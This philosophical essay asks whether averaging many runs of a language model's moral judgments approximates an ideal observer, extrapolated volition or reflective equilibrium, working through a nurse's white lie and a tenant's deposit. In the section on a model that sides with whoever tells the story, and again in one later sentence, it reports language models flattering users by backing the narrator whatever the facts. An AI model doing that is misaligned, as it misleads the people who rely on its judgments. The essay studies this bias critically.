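Averaging only partly achieves an ideal observer's dispassion, because it removes the variation in a judge's moods but keeps the average mood. The averaged answers of someone who is usually irritable and occasionally cheerful will resemble those of a mildly irritable judge, whereas an ideal observer would not be irritable at all. Averaging would remove the effect of mood only if the judge's moods happened to balance around calm.

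Accidents of attention are harder to cancel than moods, because overlooking something usually causes an error in one direction. Suppose the nurse's question mentions an unsigned will. One run in ten notices that a patient who expects to recover will put off signing it, and rates the lie 20. The other nine miss this and rate the lie 80. The average is 74, and a thousand runs would give about the same result. An ideal observer would notice the will every time and, if the run that noticed it weighed it properly, would rate the lie 20. The nine runs all err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel, and they outweigh the run that noticed. This is a counterexample to the third premise as it stands, because averaging cancels accidents of attention only when they push in opposite directions about equally often.

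The same example shows that averaging does little to bring a model closer to omniscience. An average can reflect only what the runs took into account, so if the question had left out the will, no number of runs would supply it. Averaging does nothing for omnipercipience either. Combining a thousand conventional sentences about a patient's fear does not produce a vivid sense of what it would be like to discover, with a week to live, that everybody at the bedside had been pretending.

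Disinterestedness needs more care because there are several kinds of impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, which says that a judge is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if the judge's actions don't depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer. That suggests a simple test, which is to swap the people's places and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge is partial, and answering the original question repeatedly won't change that.

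Firth's final condition, that the observer be an otherwise normal person, is one no language model meets, averaged or not.

### A prejudiced judge asked a thousand times

Suppose a judge decides what share of a disputed deposit a landlord must return to a tenant, and in one case the fair share is 60%. The judge has a lasting dislike of tenants, which lowers every figure by 20 points, and moods that vary from day to day, which add random variation with a standard deviation of 15 points. We ask the judge to decide this case on a thousand different days, each time with no memory of the earlier decisions.

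The figures scatter around 40%. The table shows the average as we include more of them, along with its 95% margin of error, calculated from the scatter alone.

| Decisions averaged | 95% margin | Chance that the margin includes the fair 60% | Chance that the tenant gets at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±29 points | 73% | 25% |
| 10 | ±9 points | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | ±1 point | practically 0 | practically 0 |

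A single answer from the model is unreliable, and its wide margin of error shows this. Averaging a thousand answers cancels the random variation but leaves the bias, now measured to within a point. Someone who mistook the narrow margin for accuracy would be more confident in the wrong answer than before.

Averaging reduces the expected squared error from 625 to 400, and no tenant gets only 10% because of the judge's mood that day. But without averaging, a quarter of tenants in this position would have received at least half. Whether averaging is an improvement depends on whether we object more to occasional large injustices than to a smaller one that is certain. Either way, the average differs from the decision of an impartial spectator, who would have returned 60%.

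Smith distinguished calming down from becoming impartial. When we are about to act, passion magnifies everything that concerns us. Once we have acted, the passion fades, and we could in principle look at our conduct as coolly as a stranger would. Smith thought we seldom do, because our self-love remains. Thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often avoid looking at whatever might lead us to do so.

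Telling the judge to be fair is not enough either. According to *The Partially Impartial Spectator* (2023), psychological research has found that trying to be impartial often strengthens people's prejudices against others and their bias towards themselves. If so, repeating the instruction before each of the thousand decisions might move the average further from 60%.

A real case shows more clearly what does correct a prejudice. John Newton was an English captain of slave ships who later campaigned against the trade, and Ben-Moshe uses Newton's 1788 pamphlet to show how people can come to see past the outlook of their own society. To readers who thought of Africans as savages, Newton replied that he had often slept alone in their towns in a house full of goods, with only a mat for a door, which nobody in London would dare to do. He also invited readers to imagine the trade from the captives'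 side, describing people who had never seen the sea and believed that the crew had bought them to eat. Ben-Moshe does not claim that Newton became a perfectly impartial spectator, but the pamphlet gave readers new facts and another point of view, which repeating a question does not provide.

### A model that sides with whoever tells the story

Some language models have a similar prejudice in favour of the person telling the story. The Gemma model in the consistency training experiment showed it in nearly half of its test cases. Suppose a model backs the narrator in 70% of runs, whoever the narrator is, and two flatmates who have quarrelled over a broken chair each give it their own account.

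If each flatmate gets an answer from a single run, the chance that both are told they are in the right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If each gets the majority answer from 25 runs, the chance is about 97%. Voting makes the answer to each flatmate more consistent, but it also makes the two answers more likely to contradict each other. Hume thought a common viewpoint would prevent this sort of contradiction.

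Hume returned to the point in a later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Calling someone "my enemy" expresses the speaker's own view, which nobody else need share, while calling the same person "vicious" claims that others should agree. A model that tells each flatmate that the other behaved badly makes the second kind of claim on evidence that supports only the first. Such a model resembles the indulgent and partial spectator that Smith described. He thought our moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when that spectator is near and the impartial one is far away.

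Smith's remedy would be to give the model both accounts together, or a neutral one, so that it judges from a third position. This may fail, because a model can have other biases and a neutral account may leave out something that matters. But it addresses the problem of hearing only one side, which more runs of either flatmate's version would not.

### Objections to the observer

Many philosophers doubt that the ideal observer is a fixed standard, as this section has assumed in saying that the average falls short of it. Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in 1955, raised the possibility that two observers could satisfy every condition and still react differently because they were brought up differently. If some ideal observers would approve of the nurse's lie and others would not, the lie would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition, which requires all ideal observers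 to agree in approving or disapproving.

Defenders of the theory disagree about whether ideal observers would all reach the same answers. Taliaferro reports that Thomas Carson's 1984 version allows ideal observers to disagree, but in his own 1988 version he sees no reason to expect them to. Ben-Moshe quotes Carson's view that there may be objectively correct answers to some moral questions and not to others. There might then be a correct answer about torture for amusement but not about the nurse's lie. Michael Smith thinks that talk of moral reasons presupposes that fully rational people would converge. Nobody can test whether ideal observers would agree, so the dispute depends on how much of our moral disagreement would remain without ignorance and partiality.

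If ideal observers did disagree, averaging their verdicts would make little sense. *Ideal disagreement* (2010) contrasts such disagreement with the ordinary kind between two thermometers. When thermometers differ, at least one is wrong, and taking more readings is a sensible response. Two ideal observers who differ have no faults for averaging to cancel, and both might reject a figure halfway between their verdicts.

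A second objection is that we cannot tell what an ideal observer would judge. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) quotes several philosophers who raise this objection. One of them, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, doubts that we can even begin to anticipate such a being's reactions. An observer who knows everything might respond to remote consequences that no human could trace.

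Kawall replies that we can predict an ideal observer's judgments without being ideal observers ourselves. A zoologist can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. We can be confident that an ideal observer would condemn a given case of torture, and we can say why. Nobody has offered a reason to think that the observer's opinion of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though this is conceivable. In hard cases we may well get the observer's verdict wrong, just as utilitarians may get a complicated calculation of consequences wrong. Kawall considers this a limit on our knowledge rather than a flaw in the theory.

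The reply works better for the torture example than for the nurse example. People seldom need help with a question when they can confidently predict an ideal observer's answer, and a model's answers to such questions hardly vary between runs. On questions where the model's answers do split, people's predictions of the ideal observer's answer are likely to be uncertain too.

### The average as a modest substitute

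Both objections might seem to favour the average. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, but anyone with access to a model can ask it a question a thousand times, and two people who do so with the same model, settings and wording will get nearly the same average. Part of Sayre-McCord's complaint was that an inaccessible observer leaves people without a common standard for coordinating their judgments, and an average could at least provide one.

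Averaging might also seem less arbitrary than appealing to an ideal observer. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* challenges philosophers who think our responses make things right or wrong to explain why they count only responses under ideal conditions, rather than all actual ones. A realist can answer that well-placed observers are better at detecting moral facts, but someone who thinks our responses create those facts cannot. Averaging avoids the question because it counts every run equally.

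But averaging is arbitrary too, because the thousand runs have to come from some model, at some temperature, with some wording, and each combination can have a different centre. Having many averages is at least as big a problem as the possibility that there are several ideal observers. Counting every run equally is also a choice, and it gives the nine runs that left out the will, together, nine times the weight of the one that included it.

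Ben-Moshe agrees that Firth's ideal observer is too remote from human beings to guide them, and builds a more attainable one out of Smith's spectator. This observer need not be omniscient, but it does need enough knowledge for the case at hand, sympathy, and impartiality among everyone affected. People can work towards its standpoint from their ordinary experience of judging others and being judged. Its most important difference from an average is that it can still judge a whole society mistaken, such as a society of slaveholders. If the average were the standard, the model's usual verdict would be correct by definition.

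A defender may answer that the average is only a method for estimating the right verdict and need not define it. Kawall defends ideal observer theory with the same distinction. The theory defines what makes an act right, and people can use any method that works to find out which acts are right. But then the average has to be a method that works. Kawall accepts the methods that the theory's critics recommend in its place. One of these critics, Marilyn Friedman, puts dialogue with other people first because she thinks nobody can be trusted to detect their own biases by unaided thinking. Running one prompt a thousand times is much closer to unaided thinking than to dialogue.

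Applied to the nurse's case, Friedman's advice would be to tell the model about the will, ask how the patient's daughter would describe the situation, and show the answer to a colleague who disagrees. Each step might change the verdict for a reason an ideal observer would recognise. Repeated runs are worth adding after these steps, when what remains to be removed is mainly random variation between answers.

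## Averaging compared with extrapolated volition and reflective equilibrium

An ideal observer is someone else, whose verdict people can only try to predict. Extrapolated volition and reflective equilibrium are standards based on how people's actual views would develop. Extrapolated volition is what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want after knowing more, thinking longer and becoming more like the person or people they wish to be. Reflective equilibrium is the state someone reaches by adjusting their moral judgments and principles until they fit together. Both processes start from a judge's present answers, so the average of those answers might seem a reasonable estimate of where either would end.

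### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extrapolated volition as a goal for an AI far more capable than people. In the essay's introductory example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. The essay calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Somebody who asked Fred a hundred times and averaged his answers would still give him box A.

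Extrapolation accounts for motives a person hopes to outgrow as well as for missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting other people. Fred hopes to outgrow this hatred and believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how far anyone can trust such an extrapolation:

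- Spread is the extent to which the extrapolated wish is unpredictable. Somebody might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Somebody might not want a banana after getting one, but complain if they didn't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, the wish would make no sense to them.

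Spread concerns where a judge's views would end up, whereas the seven yeses and three noes about the nurse show only where they are now. A model might split seven to three today even though every better-informed version of it would answer no. Another might answer yes in all ten runs, yet go either way after further thought. The average of the runs is also at zero distance from what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", the person's actual decision.

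### Acting only on agreement

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating all of humanity's wishes, including how people would influence each other as they grew, and acting where the results agree. The strength and clarity of the wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also require more agreement before steering people towards a specific outcome than before preventing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.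 If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

Yudkowsky was still changing the proposal while finishing the essay. In a later passage, he demotes the rules about how much agreement each kind of action needs, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design. He still insists that nobody should force the procedure to give an answer, and accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, also has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

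Averaging has no such stopping rule. Suppose 100 extrapolations of the nurse's own views end with 60 in favour of the lie and 40 against. A majority vote selects the lie, and a thousand more extrapolations would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and he thinks that might be enough agreement to act on. But the 99% is confidence about the size of the majority, and about a fifth of people would still disagree.

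The nurse could look for a step that all 100 extrapolations accept instead of following the 60. Asking the patient how much they want to know, for example, would still let the nurse offer either comfort or the truth afterwards. Yudkowsky similarly suspects that people would want the AI to choose something acceptable across the range of possible wishes rather than its best guess at a single person's ideal decision.

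But holding back has drawbacks. If the patient asks, "Am I dying?", the nurse has to respond, and silence may give the answer away. A majority vote at least produces a recommendation when waiting is impossible. Yudkowsky was designing an AI whose mistakes could affect everyone permanently, so the case for waiting is much stronger for his AI than for the nurse.

### Stable judgments as a starting point

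The philosopher John Rawls published an early version of reflective equilibrium in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. The article compares ethics with inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. Just as logicians look for rules that match people's careful judgments about evidence, Rawls looked for principles that match the careful moral judgments of people who are reasonably intelligent, well informed, open-minded and sympathetic.

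Rawls counts only some judgments. The judges must have nothing to fear or gain from their decision, must have looked into the facts and must feel certain. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and everyone concerned must have had a chance to state their side. The judgments must also be stable. If competent judges decide similar cases one way one day and the other way the next, Rawls excludes all of those judgments because it seems unreasonable to trust any of them.

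Repeated answers can therefore help test which judgments to start from in Rawls's method. The nurse's question would fail this test because the answers to it vary. Rawls would set the question aside rather than record the average. He would then look for principles that fit steadier judgments and apply them to the nurse's case. The result could be no, even though the model answered yes in 70% of runs.

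Ten runs are only a rough test of stability. Suppose a researcher keeps a judgment only if all ten runs agree. A judgment that the model gives 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of being kept, and one that it gives 99% of the time has about a 90% chance. But one that it gives 90% of the time still has about a 35% chance. Rawls also required agreement between different competent judges, which repeated runs of one model cannot provide.

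One of Rawls's arguments resembles the case for averaging. He wrote that personal leanings tend to cancel out when principles have to fit many people's judgments about a wide variety of cases. But this cancelling happens across different people rather than across one person's repeated answers, and it produces principles that can overrule some of the judgments they were based on. For example, people often blame others for character traits that they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When somebody points out that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many decide that their blame was a mistake. Before that conversation, they might have expressed the same blame every time anyone asked, in which case averaging their answers would not have corrected it.

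By 1971, Rawls had developed this into the method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes. People compare their considered judgments with a wide range of principles and the arguments for and against those principles, and may revise anything that does not fit. Their sense of justice might undergo what Rawls called a "radical shift", and they may also form judgments on matters where they had none.

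Rawls still let people discard judgments in which they had little confidence, and critics think this could remove what reflection needs. The encyclopedia gives the example of somebody with far-right commitments who also feels a weak, uncertain attraction to equality and liberty. If they discard that attraction at the start, they lose the chance to find principles that support it. The model's three noes might be like that attraction. A stability test would discard all ten answers, and a majority vote would discard only the three noes. Somebody who wants to reflect on the question should read the noes before discarding them.

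### Drawing again or changing the distribution

Asking again draws another answer from a judge's present distribution, whereas reflection can change the distribution. Suppose ten runs about the nurse split seven to three, and somebody then adds to the question that the patient asked the doctor that morning to hide nothing. In ten new runs, the model answers no every time. More runs of the original question would not have revealed this, because the question lacked that fact. The three noes were not early signs of it either, because the original runs would have split the same way if the patient had asked the doctor for good news only.

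A defender of averaging could reply that the average may still be the best available forecast of where reflection will lead. Probability theory offers some support for this. Someone who is 70% sure the answer is yes, and expects to learn the truth tomorrow, should expect a 70% chance of ending at yes. If they expected anything else, they could predict how their opinion would change, and should already have changed it. If a model's share of yeses behaved like such a probability, it would already account for every direction reflection might take.

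A researcher could test this by collecting questions that a model answers yes in 70% of runs, giving it more facts and arguments, and checking whether it ends at yes on about 70% of them. A model that flatters its users would fail, since the other side's arguments would usually move its verdicts against the user. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast is a poor substitute for reflection, because its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and more runs cannot reduce that.

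The contrast is less sharp for models that reason before answering, because each run then includes a little reflection. Averaging such runs combines the results of many short reflections, all based on the same information. Averaging could achieve some of the same benefit as reflection if reflection mostly removes accidental influences on verdicts. But if reflection leads to new verdicts, averaging the earlier ones cannot produce them.

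### What reflection does to people's verdicts

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection makes people's moral judgments less dependent on the order of the questions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, both of which would kill one other person. Everyone rated flipping a switch to divert the boxcar onto a track with one person on it. Some also rated pushing a person into its path, and the others rated pulling a lever to drop a person into its path.

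The experimenters told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing the case and arguments for and against each action, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49 for the others. The table shows the average ratings across both groups, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

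| Action | Rated first | Rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a person | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a person | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Flipping the switch seemed much worse to people who had just considered pushing or dropping somebody. Among those who rated both the switch and the push, 24% gave them the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first.

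Neither philosophical training nor reflection measurably reduced these order effects, although the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small reductions. But reflection did change the verdicts. Only 39% of the people who had to reflect rated the two actions equally, compared with 54% of the others. Averaging ratings from both orders would instead have balanced the effect of order without changing the individual verdicts.

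The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In another part of the experiment, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers took the risk, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Reflection did not reduce this effect either. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)* reports that later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

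Thinking alone for a minute or two is much less reflection than Rawls or Yudkowsky had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that somebody seeking reflective equilibrium could learn about order effects from psychology and compensate for them. That may be possible, but it is apparently not easy, since philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems or framing effects were about as susceptible to such effects as other philosophers.

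### What reasoning does to a model's verdicts

The evidence about longer reasoning in language models is limited and mixed. In Madur's comparison of five models with and without reasoning, few verdicts changed. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named in support of a verdict, which happened on 9% to 19% of scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.1 named utilitarianism somewhat more often when it reasoned and three other models hardly changed, but these shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

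Reasoning sometimes reduced the influence of irrelevant details. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with reasoning. But when they reasoned, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each became inconsistent on one of ten pairs of reworded scenarios. These numbers are too small to establish that reasoning makes verdicts steadier in general.

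*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found a clearer shift in one direction when it tested whether models act on their own moral judgments. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 did not always do so. When the experimenters asked them to think about what was at stake before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments, and by more than after an equally long task unrelated to morality. On OLMo-3, naming the relevant moral norm accounted for about a third of the effect. However, the paper compared choices only with the model's own judgments, so a model with bad judgment might act worse after thinking.

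Models' reasoning also favors some kinds of moral argument over others. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classified models' reasoning about trolley dilemmas and found that it appealed more to duties than to consequences overall. More capable models appealed increasingly to duties when the two groups of potential victims were the same size, and to consequences when the sizes differed. Two models could therefore diverge as they reflect at length on the same dilemma, because they tend to use different kinds of argument.

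### Averaging the results of many reflections

A defender of averaging can accept all this and average the verdicts the model reaches after reflection instead of its first answers. A researcher could give the model every relevant fact and the best arguments on each side, let it reconsider until its verdict stops changing, and repeat the process many times with the material in different orders. Six arguments can be ordered in 720 ways, but a random sample of those orders would be enough.

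This is an improvement, because every reflection would include the patient's request to the doctor. It also deals with path dependence, the possibility that the result depends on the order of reflection, without letting one arbitrary order decide. Rawls acknowledged that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which principles somebody accepts. Whether averaging is the right response depends on why the results differ.

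Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings of the switch illustrate the difficulty. The switch was rated 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after the push, for an average of 3.7. If thinking about the push temporarily makes every killing seem worse, the order effect is a distortion and 3.2 is the right rating. If it instead helps people notice that flipping a switch also kills somebody, 4.2 is the better informed rating. The average is correct only if both orders distort the rating by the same amount in opposite directions. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the explanations predict the same numbers.

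Some order effects may be impossible to remove, even in principle. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati challenged accounts like Peter Railton's because they doubted that one person could take in all the information a fully informed self would need. People can learn some things only by living through them, and one experience can change the next. A patient who has discovered that a kind nurse was lying can no longer learn what it is like to take comfort from nurses without ever having had reason to doubt them. A patient who is comforted first can know both experiences but may feel the betrayal more sharply, so neither order is obviously neutral.

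Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that theories which ground people's reasons in what their improved selves would want produce too many such selves. Their advice may be indeterminate, or they may recommend options that have no common measure. Averaging obscures the first problem by turning contradictory advice into one number, and it cannot address the second. If one improved version of a nurse weighs comfort against honesty, and another thinks no amount of comfort can compensate for a lie, there is no shared scale on which to take a mean.

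### Who sets the weights

Any average of reflections also needs weights, and equal weights are less neutral than they seem because the result can depend on how the considerations are divided. Suppose the model considers the patient's comfort, the patient's right to know and the family's trust in the staff, and its verdict is yes only when comfort comes first. Across all possible orders, a third of the reflections end in yes. If comfort is then divided into less fear and better sleep, one of these comes first in half of the possible orders, so the share of yeses rises to a half. The division adds no new information, but it changes the majority verdict from no to a tie.

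The researcher also has to decide how long each reflection lasts, which arguments to include and which changes count as improvements. If the model chose the weights after reflecting, the researcher would still have to decide which reflection should make that choice. Yudkowsky's answer is to start from people's present standards. A person can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then let that wiser self revise the definition again. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and accepts this as long as the outcome is good.

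If no set of weights is privileged, a researcher can still learn from the results by continuing each reflection with the opposing reasons added. Suppose 60 reflections end in yes and 40 in no. If the model then changes most of the 60 yes answers to no, saying it had overlooked something, the disagreement came from incomplete reflection, and the original average would have been misleading. But agreement reached this way is weak evidence if the model is giving in to a majority. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, models that debated came to agree closely without becoming more accurate. The researcher should therefore check whether the reasons explain the change, and whether the change persists when the model isn't told how many reflections were on each side.

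According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends a similar inquiry when two people reach different equilibria. They would trace where they diverged, such as in their first judgments or in the principles they considered, and ask at each point whose decision was better. If they find no mistake on either side, both positions may be equally justified. For the nurse, two policies could be defensible, perhaps never lying to a patient, or never volunteering bad news. A nurse could follow either one consistently, but a nurse who followed the average would lie to some patients and not to others in the same situation, which neither policy allows.
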